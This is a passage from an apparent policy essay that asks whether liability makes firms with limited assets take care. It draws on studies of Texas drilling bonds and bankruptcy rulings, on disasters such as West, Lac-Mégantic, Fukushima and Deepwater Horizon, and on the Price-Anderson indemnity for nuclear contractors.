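Texas changed the law in the other direction in 2001. Oil and gas drillers may leave behind leaking wells that somebody must plug, and a small driller can go bankrupt before it pays. The new law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, in the form of a bond under which an outside company promises to pay the state if the driller does not.

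*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses Texas administrative records to study an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers. Large producers could already pay for their clean-ups, so the requirement should mainly have affected small ones. Under it, small firms produced less and their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some of it stopped, chiefly at high-cost wells where the harm to society may have exceeded the benefit.

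The parent companies in the Bestfoods study changed how carefully their plants operated, while the Texas drillers changed how carefully they operated and how much they drilled. The model in the previous section predicts both effects.

Boomhower's comparison does not isolate the threat of having to pay, however. Insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. A driller with a poor record therefore faced a higher premium every year, before anything went wrong, and might find its business unprofitable. Some of the improvement may have come from insurers driving out the worst firms, and some from the remaining firms taking more care. Either would count as a success for the law, but only the second would show that the remaining firms had previously been careless because they could not pay.

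The bonds also did not cover all the eventual costs. A bond's amount depends on how many wells a company operates, not on what it would cost to plug them, so it can make a driller more careful and still leave taxpayers with much of the bill. In one year of the COVID-19 pandemic, 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas and left behind many abandoned wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*.

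### Clean-up duties that survive bankruptcy

Apex Oil went bankrupt in 1987 and later emerged as a reorganised company. Some twenty years afterwards, the government asked a federal court to make it clean up a site it had contaminated before the bankruptcy. The company argued that, because the work would cost about $150 million, the duty to do it was a debt that bankruptcy had already cancelled. The court disagreed in 2008 because the law the government had used, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), lets it demand a clean-up but not money. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the decision in 2009.

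The ruling matters most to a polluter's lenders, because if a clean-up duty survives bankruptcy, the polluter pays for it with money that would otherwise have gone to them.

In *Bankruptcy Claim Dischargeability and Public Externalities*, Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, studied what happened next. Companies that operated only in the Seventh Circuit, and so were likely to go bankrupt there, cut their on-site toxic releases by between 12% and 30%, according to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*. Many of their lenders also wrote stricter conditions on toxic waste into their loans. These findings show how liability can influence a firm whose shareholders have nothing left to lose, because its lenders still have money at stake and a say in how the firm is run.

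Starks, discussing a later paper on the same ruling, noted that Ohlrogge had only 55 Seventh Circuit firms. The later paper, *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022), covers 563 public companies across the country. It found that after the ruling, only heavy polluters with an above-average risk of default for their industry did more to prevent pollution and released less of the chemicals that RCRA covers. These companies also paid more to borrow, and their bonds and shares lost value. Heavy polluters in good financial health didn't change, nor did releases of chemicals outside RCRA.

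Starks questioned whether companies elsewhere belonged in the sample, since the ruling formally bound only courts in the Seventh Circuit. Chen and colleagues answer that lawyers and regulators across the country quickly responded to it, and they show that the EPA also evaluated more facilities outside the circuit. That supports a nationwide effect, but it also means companies may have cleaned up to satisfy inspectors. This explanation is less likely because financially healthy heavy polluters showed no change, unless the EPA concentrated on the weak ones. The financial crisis is another possible explanation, because the court ruled in July 2008, weeks before the worst of the crisis, when weak companies were losing access to credit anyway. The crisis alone would not explain why releases of RCRA chemicals fell and releases of other chemicals did not.

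Evidence from an earlier reduction in lenders' liability supports the same conclusion. In 1996, Congress narrowed the circumstances in which secured lenders in one circuit were liable for a bankrupt borrower's pollution. Chen and colleagues report that Bellon (2021) found that pollution and violations then rose and prevention fell. Che and Spier's model predicts the opposite, because lenders who fear liability charge more interest, which leaves the borrower with less to lose. But lenders in that model cannot observe or control what the borrower does, and the stricter loan conditions that Ohlrogge found suggest that real lenders sometimes can.

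In a separate study, *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge tracked about 350 companies before and after they filed for bankruptcy. As they approached bankruptcy, they exceeded their water pollution limits 50% more often, and serious violations rose by 80%. Pollution fell back to its earlier level once they filed. Ohlrogge suggests that this is because control passed from shareholders with little left to lose to creditors with a great deal to lose. A simpler explanation is that the firms had run out of money for pollution controls and bankruptcy gave them some. Ohlrogge acknowledges that bankruptcy can bring cash to a company that could not afford to comply. The Apex ruling is better evidence about incentives, because it changed what lenders stood to lose without giving any firm more cash.

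### Patients who cannot sue

In the evidence so far, firms behave worse when they or their backers have less to lose. Research on military medicine gives a different result. A 1950 Supreme Court decision barred active-duty members of the US armed forces from suing over negligent care at military hospitals. Their spouses and children could sue over care at the same hospitals, and anyone treated at a civilian hospital could also sue.

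In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared the care that service members and their families received. The two groups differ in age and health, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore used closures of hospitals on military bases, which sent patients to civilian hospitals. A closure gave service members the right to sue, which their families already had. If the two groups' care changed by different amounts, liability was a plausible reason.

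Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from suits lowered spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Liability had apparently led doctors to order extra tests and treatment that did not visibly improve patients' health. In the model's terms, doctors were already at the point where another dollar of care barely reduced the risk. This is the most encouraging result in the literature for people who think indemnities are mostly harmless, since it suggests that removing liability can save money without making anyone less safe.

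It would be a mistake to take it as a general finding.

Service members are mostly young and healthy, so few die in hospital whatever their doctors do, and a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. Training, colleagues' opinions and daily contact with patients also keep doctors careful, whereas a chemical plant's managers have no such relationship with its neighbours.

The comparison also provides more evidence about liability shields than about indemnities. When a service member's wife sues over treatment at a military hospital, the federal government is the defendant and pays any damages, so her doctor in effect has a first-dollar indemnity. The service member himself cannot sue, so his doctor has a complete shield. Both spouses can sue if they are treated at a civilian hospital, so the closures reveal the difference between the indemnity and the shield. Doctors apparently did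 more for patients who could sue, even though the doctors themselves would not have paid the damages. They may have feared the investigation, the mark on their record or the unpleasantness of being accused. If so, a claim can influence behaviour even when an indemnity covers the damages, although in this case it brought no measurable benefit.

### From frequent harms to rare ones

All of these studies concern harms that are frequent and small compared with a catastrophe. Economists can study landfill waste, abandoned wells and hospital treatment because there are thousands of cases to compare. Together, the studies are strong evidence that a firm's ability to pay affects how much care it takes at the margin, especially when it is close to insolvency. It is much less clear how far this applies to an accident that might happen once in a thousand years of operation.

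Part of the difficulty is that the firms in these studies could anticipate the cost. In 1997, 48% of the more than 900 public parent companies whose accounts Akey and Appel examined disclosed that they were already involved in a clean-up. For such a company, another clean-up bill is an ordinary business expense. A catastrophe that no firm in the industry has ever caused is easier to ignore. Also, in the last section's model, the rarer the accident, the more a firm must have at stake before liability leads it to take any care. Liability could therefore have a much smaller effect on catastrophic risk than on pollution. The effect could also be larger, because a catastrophe threatens everything the firm owns and a leaking landfill usually does not.

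The precautions also differ. Akey and Appel measured changes to equipment and processes that reduce everyday waste, and these changes may do nothing to prevent a disaster.

Larger samples would not easily settle the matter. Akey and Appel also tested whether the Bestfoods ruling put more subsidiaries out of business, which happened in about 0.2% of plant-years. Even after extending their data to 2014, they could not distinguish the estimated effect from zero, though it was large relative to that rate. Catastrophes are rarer still, and far fewer firms could cause one. If each operator had a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in a year, and removing liability doubled it, a study would need about 24,000 operator-years with liability and another 24,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. About 70 catastrophes would be expected in a sample of that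 size.

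## Disasters that cost more than the firm could pay

Catastrophes are rare, but each one leaves an unusually detailed record. Investigators work out which precautions the firm skipped and what its managers knew, and lawsuits reveal some of what everyone paid. These records help test whether the firm was careless because nobody could make it pay, or whether it misjudged the risk. If it misjudged the risk, larger damages would have made little difference, because a firm that believes an accident cannot happen expects to pay nothing.

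The model suggests, as a rough test, that a lack of assets does not explain why a firm skipped a precaution if the precaution cost so little that it was worth taking even for a firm with few assets.

A set of disasters cannot show how well liability works overall, because it includes only accidents that liability failed to prevent.

### The fertilizer depot in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, fire broke out at a small fertilizer depot in the town of West, Texas, and set off the ammonium nitrate in its main bin. The explosion killed 15 people, injured more than 260 and destroyed a school and a nursing home. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), puts the losses at nearly $250 million. The West Fertilizer Company had $1 million of liability insurance, enough to cover 0.4% of them. It had insured its own buildings and equipment for about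 $4.45 million. A spokesman for its parent company, which belonged to a local family, called it a $4 million-a-year operation and knew of no other insurance, according to PropertyCasualty360's *West Fertilizer Co had 1M in liability insurance* (2013). Step (2) of the argument, that catastrophic harm far exceeds what the operator has, is true of this firm.

The company's first insurer, Triangle, inspected the depot every year from 2006 to 2009. It asked for repairs, including to a corroded 440-volt wire, and the company put many of them off. In 2009 Triangle's inspector complained of incomplete safety programmes and found no sign of a staff safety meeting since 2006. Triangle refused to renew the policy, and the company switched to U.S. Fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board received no record of an inspection by U.S. Fire, whose lawyer said that a $1 million policy did not call for much activity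 on site. An insurer that can lose at most $1 million has as little reason to prevent a $250 million explosion as a firm that owns $1 million. Texas required amusement ride operators to carry $1.5 million of liability insurance but did not require any from depots that stored ammonium nitrate.

The record so far favours the judgment-proof explanation, but Triangle inspected the depot without ever examining the risk of an ammonium nitrate explosion. The depot stored the ammonium nitrate in wooden bins, and the Board concluded that burning wood probably spread the fire and contaminated the fertilizer with soot, which can make it easier to detonate. Many other depots used wood. One of West's suppliers, El Dorado Chemical, had lost a wooden depot in Bryan, Texas, to a fire in 2009, and its insurer made it rebuild in concrete. Yet in 2013 the Board's investigators found that El Dorado still had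 combustible bins at another site. El Dorado had far more to lose than West Fertilizer, so a lack of assets does not explain why it still had them.

Ignorance and having little to lose are hard to separate as explanations here because the second may cause the first. Finding out how ammonium nitrate behaves in a fire takes time and money, and neither the depot nor its insurer stood to lose enough to make that worthwhile. The threat of larger damages might have led one of them to investigate. It would also have given the owners a reason to pay for concrete bins, whose main benefit was to stop a fire from becoming an explosion. A fire alone could have ruined so small a firm, so the explosion added little to what its owners could lose.

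Most of the victims' settlements are confidential, so nobody can calculate what share of their losses they recovered. The town, which had to disclose its settlement, received $10.443 million, of which the depot's owner paid $143,000, according to WTAW's *City Of West Will Receive More Than $10 Million Dollars*. Two fertilizer suppliers paid the rest but denied responsibility. The town had argued that they should never have sold ammonium nitrate to such a depot. Suits like this may give solvent suppliers a reason to check on customers who could not pay for an accident themselves.

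### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

Less than three months later, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil rolled down a slope into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and caught fire. The accident killed 47 people and destroyed much of the town centre. The railway had about C$25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy the following month. Its business later sold for about US$16 million. As in West, most of the compensation came from others. About 25 companies connected with the oil or the tank cars paid roughly C$450 million into a settlement fund in exchange for protection from further claims.

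The engineer had parked the train overnight and left it unattended, with hand brakes set on all five locomotives and two other cars. Railway rules require that the hand brakes alone be able to hold a train, and that the engineer test them. As JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2014) explains, he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so the hand brakes falsely appeared strong enough. That night a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its engine, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. Investigators estimated that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes.

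Setting ten more brakes every night would have cost about $7,000 a year, assuming it took half an hour at $40 an hour. Even owners with only $16 million to lose should have paid that if the extra brakes cut the yearly chance of a disaster by more than about one in 2,000. Limited assets are therefore a poor explanation for the failure to set them.

They are a better explanation for the fire. Months earlier, someone had patched the locomotive's engine with an epoxy-like material because a standard repair would have been slow and expensive. But a railway that was merely short of cash might have done the same. Canada's Transportation Safety Board also found that the company had a weak safety culture and no functioning system for managing risk, and that the government had audited it too seldom, according to The Canadian Press' *Lax safety, infrequent audits among 18 factors that led to Lac-Megantic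 disaster*. A working risk-management system costs more than a few hand brakes, and it might have caught the faulty tests. The railway may therefore not have known that it needed the cheaper precaution because it had spent too little on managing risk.

### TEPCO and the reactors at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was a much larger firm, with shares worth 3.2 trillion yen (about $40 billion) two months before the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011. The tsunami flooded the backup generators that powered the reactors' cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. The government evacuated about 80,000 people.

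Japanese law made TEPCO strictly liable, with no cap, for damage from the Fukushima nuclear accident. The law exempted operators after an "extremely massive" natural disaster, but no court had yet interpreted that phrase. It also required TEPCO to hold 120 billion yen of cover. An early estimate put the damages at 2.5 to 4 trillion yen, compared with TEPCO's net assets of 2.5 trillion. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen.

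Ramseyer (2012), in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, argued that TEPCO acted rationally in taking the risk that a large tsunami would hit its reactors. In the previous four centuries, four earthquakes of about magnitude 8 or more had struck the Sanriku coast of north-eastern Japan, and most had brought waves over 15 metres high. TEPCO nevertheless put ten reactors on the coast to the south and prepared the Daiichi plant for a wave of 5.7 metres. Ramseyer's explanation is that a company can lose no more than its net assets, and a meltdown can easily cost more. He thinks few other industries have this problem, because most large harms fall on customers or workers rather than neighbours, and customers and workers can demand better terms for bearing the risk.

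Ramseyer's claim that the disaster was highly probable weakens this explanation. TEPCO could lose no more than its net assets of 2.5 trillion yen. If a wave that could wreck the plant came once a century, the company's expected loss was 1% of that, or 25 billion yen a year. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site and that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen. On Ramseyer's odds, the wall would have paid for itself within a few years. The managers instead asked for an outside study of the tsunami estimate.

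Suppose that a wall would have cost 50 billion yen, or 2.5 billion a year in interest at 5%, and would have removed the danger entirely. With 2.5 trillion yen at stake, TEPCO should have built it if the yearly risk was above one in 1,000. If it had expected to pay the full 10 trillion, it should have built it at any risk above one in 4,000. TEPCO's limited assets therefore made a difference only if its managers put the risk between those two figures. If they put it lower, they would not have built the wall even under full liability. If they put it higher, they neglected their shareholders' interests by not building it, perhaps because they feared having to shut the reactors down during construction.

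The true risk was probably lower than Ramseyer implies. His wave heights are the peaks along a whole coast, and heights vary greatly from place to place. In 2011 the tsunami reached 38.9 metres at its highest point, 14 to 15 metres at Daiichi and only 7 metres at TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, seven miles away. If TEPCO misjudged the danger, so did the regulators and judges who accepted its assumptions. When neighbours challenged the licence for the second plant, the courts found that TEPCO had properly planned for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake, the size of the area's earthquakes in 1646 and 1938.

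Ramseyer's argument might better explain where companies build reactors, because a safer site can cost far more than a wall. It implies that poorer companies should choose worse sites, but he does not compare companies' sites, and one comparison goes against him. Tohoku Electric's shares were worth less than a third of TEPCO's, yet it had built its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above the sea. The plant was closer to the earthquake, and its reactors shut down safely after a wave of about 13 metres.

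Companies also had a limited choice of sites. Japanese towns could vote against a reactor and sometimes drove a project away. Ramseyer (2020), in *Nuclear Reactors in Japan*, argued that communities have reactors because they applied for them to get the money. The state offered each host town about 39 billion yen in subsidies before a reactor opened and 50 billion in subsidies and other revenue over the ten years after. If the location depended largely on which towns were willing, it depended less on the owner's ability to pay for an accident.

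### Firms with more to lose

In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission tower belonging to PG&E, the electric utility for much of northern California. The falling line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting more than $30 billion in claims from that fire and others in 2017 and 2018. It had about $1.4 billion in liability insurance for the 2018 fires. The company had also been bankrupt from 2001 to 2004, after wholesale power prices soared. It paid its creditors in full that time, partly by charging customers more, and its shareholders kept their shares.

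PG&E's shares had been worth about $35 billion before the 2017 fires, so the company had as much to lose as it eventually owed. California also holds utilities liable for fires their equipment starts, even if they took due care. In principle, PG&E therefore faced close to the full threat of damages that the model requires. Yet it left a nearly century-old hook in service until it wore through. The company had not become careful enough even after one of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, killing eight people, and a jury later convicted it of breaking pipeline safety laws.

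One possible reason is that PG&E did not expect its shareholders to bear the whole loss. Utilities could ask regulators to let them recover fire costs from customers if they had managed their systems prudently. Another is that the managers who decided which towers to inspect did not own the $35 billion. Larger damages would not have corrected either problem directly.

In its bankruptcy, PG&E agreed to pay $25.5 billion. Of that, $13.5 billion went to a trust for individual victims, half of it in PG&E shares. The trust has paid victims about 70% of the losses it approved. Existing shareholders again kept their shares, though their stake shrank considerably.

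BP could pay in full for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010 a blowout on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and released oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Federal law capped liability for damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, but the cap did not protect a company guilty of gross negligence or of breaking safety rules. BP soon promised not to rely on the cap. The company largely insured itself and had been worth roughly $180 billion. It put the total cost at about $65 billion, including fines and the clean-up.

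Before the blowout, BP sent home a crew that was ready to test the cement sealing the well. A U.S. House committee reported that the test would have cost about $128,000 and taken 9 to 12 hours, on a rig that cost about $1 million a day. Skipping it saved BP at most about $650,000. BP stood to lose $65 billion, so it should have run the test if doing so lowered the chance of a blowout by even one in 100,000. The test might not have revealed the faulty cement, but a lack of assets cannot explain why BP skipped it. Either the people in charge thought the well was safe or they cared more about finishing a late and expensive job. The threat of damages apparently did not influence the decisions that mattered, though it may well have prevented accidents on other rigs.

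A 1999 accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, is a purer case of misjudgement. Workers making fuel that was more enriched than usual mixed it in buckets, a shortcut that had worked with less enriched fuel, and started a nuclear chain reaction. Two of the three workers died. They were risking their lives, which was more than a court could take from them, but the operator, JCO, had not trained them for the job. JCO's insurance covered 1 billion yen, and settling 98% of some 7,000 claims cost 12.7 billion yen. Ramseyer recounts that JCO paid what it could and its parent company paid the rest, although a court later held that the parent was not liable.

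### How an expected rescue changes incentives

No parent company could pay for Fukushima, but Japan's nuclear compensation law already allowed the state to help an operator whose insurance ran out. In 2011 the government created a body to advance TEPCO the money for compensation, which TEPCO and other nuclear companies would repay over decades. The next year the government took a majority of TEPCO's voting shares. With this support, TEPCO has paid victims more than four times what its net assets were before the accident. An ordinary bankruptcy would probably have left victims much worse off, because TEPCO's bondholders ranked ahead of them.

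A company that expects a state rescue after a disaster has an unwritten indemnity, and how this affects the care it takes depends on who benefits from the rescue. If the state pays only what the victims cannot collect from the company, the owners still lose everything, so they have the same reason to take care as before. The owners may lose less if the state also keeps the company in business.

If its owners expect no rescue, the firm with $10 billion in the earlier example spends $69 million a year on care, which brings the risk down to 1%. If they expect an even chance of a rescue that lets them keep $6 billion, their expected loss from an accident falls to $7 billion. The firm then spends about $34 million a year, and the risk rises to 1.4%. If they are certain of the rescue, they would lose only $4 billion in an accident, and the firm spends nothing on care.

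The studies of the Apex ruling suggested that lenders restrain a polluting borrower when they may lose money themselves. Lenders have less reason to do so if they expect the state to keep the borrower solvent. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment after the accident, while its bondholders kept receiving their payments. The rescue thus weakened lenders' incentive more than owners'.

Unlike an insured company, a company that expects a state rescue pays no premium for it and doesn't have to submit to inspections. But the state can impose harsh terms after the accident, such as taking control of the company or replacing its managers. A company that fears such terms keeps some of its reason to be careful, which a written first-dollar indemnity might remove.

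A government rescue is also a more realistic expectation for some companies than for others. Nobody rescued the West Fertilizer Company or the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway, although federal aid helped the people of West, Texas. Other firms could sell fertilizer, and a new owner soon restarted the trains. Tokyo and northern California, however, could not do without their electric utilities. In 2019, while PG&E was bankrupt, California created a $21 billion fund for future wildfire claims, financed equally by utilities and their customers. A utility that joins the fund has something closer to a written promise to cover its losses above a set amount.

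Ramseyer doubts that having to pay for a disaster would lead a state to insist on more safety beforehand, even if it owned the reactors. Most voters enjoy cheap electricity and live far from any reactor, while a few high earners pay much of the income tax that would fund compensation (in Japan, the top 2% of taxpayers pay about 40% of it). Politicians therefore gain little by spending more on reactor safety. After Fukushima, however, electricity customers across Japan had to cover part of the compensation through their bills, so the cost was less concentrated than he predicted. His broader point still holds, because those customers had no more say over the height of TEPCO's sea wall than its shareholders did.

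## What an indemnity removes and what it leaves

A written indemnity is more certain than an expected rescue. Step (5) of the argument is that even an indemnity removes little incentive to take care. Whether that is true depends on the size of the firm.

In the running example of a $100 billion accident, the firm with $10 billion spends $69 million a year on care, which halves the annual risk from 2% to 1%. A first-dollar indemnity leaves it no damages to avoid, so it spends nothing on care. The risk returns to 2%, and expected harm rises from $1 billion a year to $2 billion.

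| Assets ($ billion) | Annual risk without indemnity | Annual risk with first-dollar indemnity | Extra expected harm ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 2% | 1,500 |
| 40 | 0.25% | 2% | 1,750 |
| 100 or more | 0.1% | 2% | 1,900 |

The argument is right about firms with $5 billion or less, which would take no care even without an indemnity, but wrong about the $10 billion firm. That firm could pay only a tenth of the harm, yet indemnifying it adds more than half as much expected harm as indemnifying a firm that could pay for all of it. This is because the indemnity removes the smaller firm's reason to take even the first, most effective precautions.

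An excess indemnity that starts at $10 billion avoids this. The firm still loses everything it has before the state pays anything, so it spends the same $69 million, and the victims collect $100 billion instead of $10 billion. Taxpayers can expect to pay $900 million a year, compared with $2 billion under the first-dollar indemnity.

The effect of an excess indemnity depends heavily on where it starts. If the state paid everything above $5 billion, the $10 billion firm would again take no care. If it paid everything above $7.5 billion, the firm would spend about $41 million on care and the risk would be 1.3%. A starting point that suits one firm can be far too low for a richer one. Cover above $10 billion would cut a $40 billion firm's spending on care from $208 million to $69 million and quadruple the risk.

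An indemnity that starts at the value of the firm's assets can still weaken its incentive to reduce risk if its owners have future profits to protect. In the earlier variant where bankruptcy would also cost the $10 billion firm's owners $20 billion in future profits, the risk without an indemnity is a third of 1%. If the state paid everything above $10 billion, the owners could borrow against those profits to pay their share and keep the business. They would then have only $10 billion at stake, and the risk would triple to 1%.

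### Accidents the firm could have paid for

Suppose the plant can also have a smaller accident that does $1 billion of harm. The chance of this accident is 10% a year without care, and every $6.9 million spent on care halves it. Any firm with at least $1 billion can pay for the accident in full, so it spends the ideal $23 million and the chance falls to 1%. A first-dollar indemnity brings the chance back to 10%, even at a firm with $5 billion, and adds $90 million a year in expected harm.

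The loss is much greater if each dollar of care reduces the risk of both accidents. The $5 billion firm would then spend about $35 million a year on care, mostly because of the smaller accident, and this would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1.4%. Expected harm would fall by about $590 million a year. A first-dollar indemnity would eliminate this benefit, even though the firm would have done nothing to prevent the catastrophe if that were the only accident it faced. An excess indemnity starting at only $1 billion would preserve about three quarters of the benefit.

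The United States has indemnified nuclear contractors for decades, and its large payments have all been for harms closer to the smaller accident than to the catastrophe. The Department of Energy's 1999 *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* describes two settlements over a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, in which the department paid $78 million to neighbours and local businesses and $20 million to workers and frequent visitors. Landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, who said that escaping plutonium had lowered their property values, later settled for $375 million, according to the department's 2023 *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress*.

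A company the size of Honeywell, one of the department's contractors, could have paid any of these sums. For companies that large, the indemnity removed the threat of having to pay in full.

### The terms that nuclear contractors get

The Price-Anderson Act treats commercial power plants and government contractors differently. The owner of a large commercial reactor buys private insurance, with a limit of $450 million in 2021. If damages exceed that limit, the owners of all operating reactors pay up to about $138 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments together came to about $13.5 billion.

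Department of Energy contractors pay nothing towards their nuclear liability cover. The department's weapons plants, laboratories and clean-up sites are mostly government-owned and contractor-operated, and the department buys no private nuclear liability insurance for them. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) quotes with approval the department's 1983 statement to Congress that it had been right to self-insure "from the first dollar". Congress made the indemnity mandatory in 1988. In 2005 it extended the department's authority to grant it to the end of 2025, and in 2024 to the end of 2065.

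The indemnity covers anyone who may be liable for a nuclear accident arising from the department's work in the United States. A 1957 Senate report gave the example of an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. The main exceptions are workers' compensation claims, acts of war and some property at the site. Courts may not award punitive damages that the government would have to pay. The indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a contractor whose managers knowingly broke the safety rules would pay no more in damages than one whose managers followed them.

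The ceiling was about $13.7 billion per accident from 2018, and the department adjusts it for inflation every five years. It limits both what victims can claim and what the government promises to pay. The arrangement therefore indemnifies from the first dollar up to the ceiling and shields against liability above it. The shield may be temporary, because the Act commits Congress to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate victims fully, and the President must send Congress a plan within 90 days of a court finding that damages may exceed the limit.

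Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets the Department of Energy and some other agencies indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks in work that helps national defence. Officials decide case by case, and subcontractors are not covered automatically. In 2023 the department described this indemnity as excluding gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but the exclusion in the standard clause is narrower. It applies when wilful misconduct or bad faith by one of the contractor's principal officials causes the loss, so negligence by lower-level staff, however gross, does not trigger it. When the exclusion applies, the contractor loses indemnity for the government's own claims against it and for damage to its own property, but keeps it for claims by members of the public.

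Opponents of the Price-Anderson Act who answered a departmental inquiry in 2021 called it corporate welfare. The act spares commercial reactor owners from damages above the industry's pool, and economists have tried to estimate what that is worth. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the liability limit was worth about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated the figure in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Because there have been so few accidents, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed probability of the worst ones.

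Neither figure measures the loss of safety. In the example, a first-dollar indemnity saves the $10 billion firm $169 million a year in care and expected damages but adds $1 billion a year in expected harm. It saves the $5 billion firm $100 million a year but, if the catastrophe is the only possible harm, leaves the firm's care unchanged and adds no expected harm.

### What contractors say they would do without it

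In 1999 the Department of Energy told Congress that existing and potential contractors would be extremely reluctant to work for it without the indemnity. Several nonprofit contractors had said they would have to stop working for it. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group, whose eleven members include Bechtel, Honeywell and Westinghouse, repeated the warning in 2021. It argued that if companies like these left, the department would have to rely on federal employees or on less competent, "judgment-proof" contractors.

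The model supports this argument. Suppose the government withdraws its indemnity from a $40 billion firm, hoping it will start spending $208 million a year on care. Instead, the firm leaves and a $5 billion firm takes over the plant. The new operator takes no care either and may be less skilled, and the victims of a $100 billion accident can now collect only $5 billion. Everyone is worse off except perhaps the taxpayer.

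But the argument supports offering enough cover to keep good contractors, and that cover does not have to start from the first dollar. Contractors also have an interest in saying they would leave. When the department's authority lapsed in 1987 and 1988, it offered indemnities under Public Law 85-804 instead. At least one major contractor turned down a project on those terms, but five expiring contracts went ahead on them. So some companies will accept weaker protection, at least for a while, though the lapse did not test whether they would work without any.

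The universities that run national laboratories have a stronger case for indemnity than the companies do, because without it a university would be risking money meant for teaching and other research. The University Laboratory Group (2021) wrote that nonprofits would probably reduce or end their role in running the laboratories if they lost indemnity. Public universities also worried that the cost of a nuclear accident would shift from the federal government to their states.

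The group also argued that the indemnity spares universities from weighing research decisions against the risk of nuclear liability, and that without it they might avoid riskier research that serves the national interest. In the model's terms, their argument is that the indemnity raises their activity level. They see this as a benefit, and it may be one, because the public gains from research in ways that earn the university no income. But liability is supposed to make an operator consider whether a dangerous project is worth its risk, and by the universities' own account the indemnity lets them leave that question to the government.

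The contractors' group wrote that there is "no evidence" that nuclear liability protection has made contractors less careful. There is hardly any evidence either way, because every contractor whose work carries a nuclear risk has had the same cover since 1988, so nobody can compare them with similar contractors who lack it.

The Department of Energy went further in 2023 and claimed that the indemnity "enhances, rather than detracts from" contractors' motivation to work safely, because it attracts better contractors and because indemnified contractors must obey nuclear safety rules. The first reason repeats the argument about departing contractors. The second concerns the safety rules, which Congress could impose on contractors without granting them an indemnity. The statutory penalties for breaking those rules have also been small compared with the damages the government has paid. By January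 1999, 28 penalties had totalled just under $2 million.

Indemnified contractors also avoid supervision by an insurer. In the 1990s, the only company selling nuclear liability insurance said it would insure a departmental site only after an engineering review, and only if the department agreed to carry out the resulting recommendations. By 2021, however, the company was unlikely to cover the department's existing sites on any terms, so ending the indemnity would probably not have led it to inspect them.

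### Making negligent contractors repay

Several critics wanted to keep the indemnity for victims and remove its protection for careless contractors. Brown (2021), who represented contractors, recounts the dispute from their side in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*. In 1985 Keiki Kehoe, speaking for several environmental groups, told a House committee that the department should compensate the public fully and then sue any contractor whose negligence had caused the accident. Senator Howard Metzenbaum wanted the government to recover its money in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee, wrote that the government should not bear the whole cost of an accident that was "the fault of a reckless contractor".

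A right of recovery would turn the first-dollar indemnity into something like a negligence rule. Suppose the state pays the victims and can recover from the firm only if the firm spent less than $50 million a year on care, which counts as gross negligence. The $10 billion firm then spends $50 million, and its risk is 1.2%. That is slightly higher than the 1% under strict liability without an indemnity, but far lower than the 2% under an unconditional indemnity. The $5 billion firm also spends $50 million, because taking no care would cost it $100 million a year in expected repayments. Under strict liability without an indemnity, it would spend less on care.

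The contractors replied that nobody can define gross negligence precisely, so they would have to assume they had no cover. They may be right that courts would apply the term unpredictably after a disaster. If a court found gross negligence after every accident, the $10 billion firm would face the same threat as without an indemnity and would spend $69 million on care. Unpredictable rulings therefore give contractors a reason to refuse the work, but there is little reason to expect those who stay to take less care.

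A better objection to letting the government recover from a contractor at fault was that it would delay settlements. Contractors facing claims over the same accident can now share lawyers and settle quickly, because none of them will have to pay. If one of them might have to, each would hire its own lawyers and try to blame the others. Paying the victims before deciding who was at fault would reduce the problem, but a contractor might still resist any settlement that could be used against it later.

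The department changed its position. In October 1985 a senior official said it "would not object" to a right of recovery for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Four months later it opposed one because such imprecise terms might drive contractors away. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, supported renewing the indemnity. In March 1988 the Senate set aside Metzenbaum's amendment by 53 votes to 41, even though Senator Dale Bumpers had already capped the government's recovery at the contractor's award fee. Congress settled on the civil penalties instead. In 2005 a House committee tried a much narrower provision, covering only intentional misconduct by a contractor's officers and managers, but the final law left that out too.

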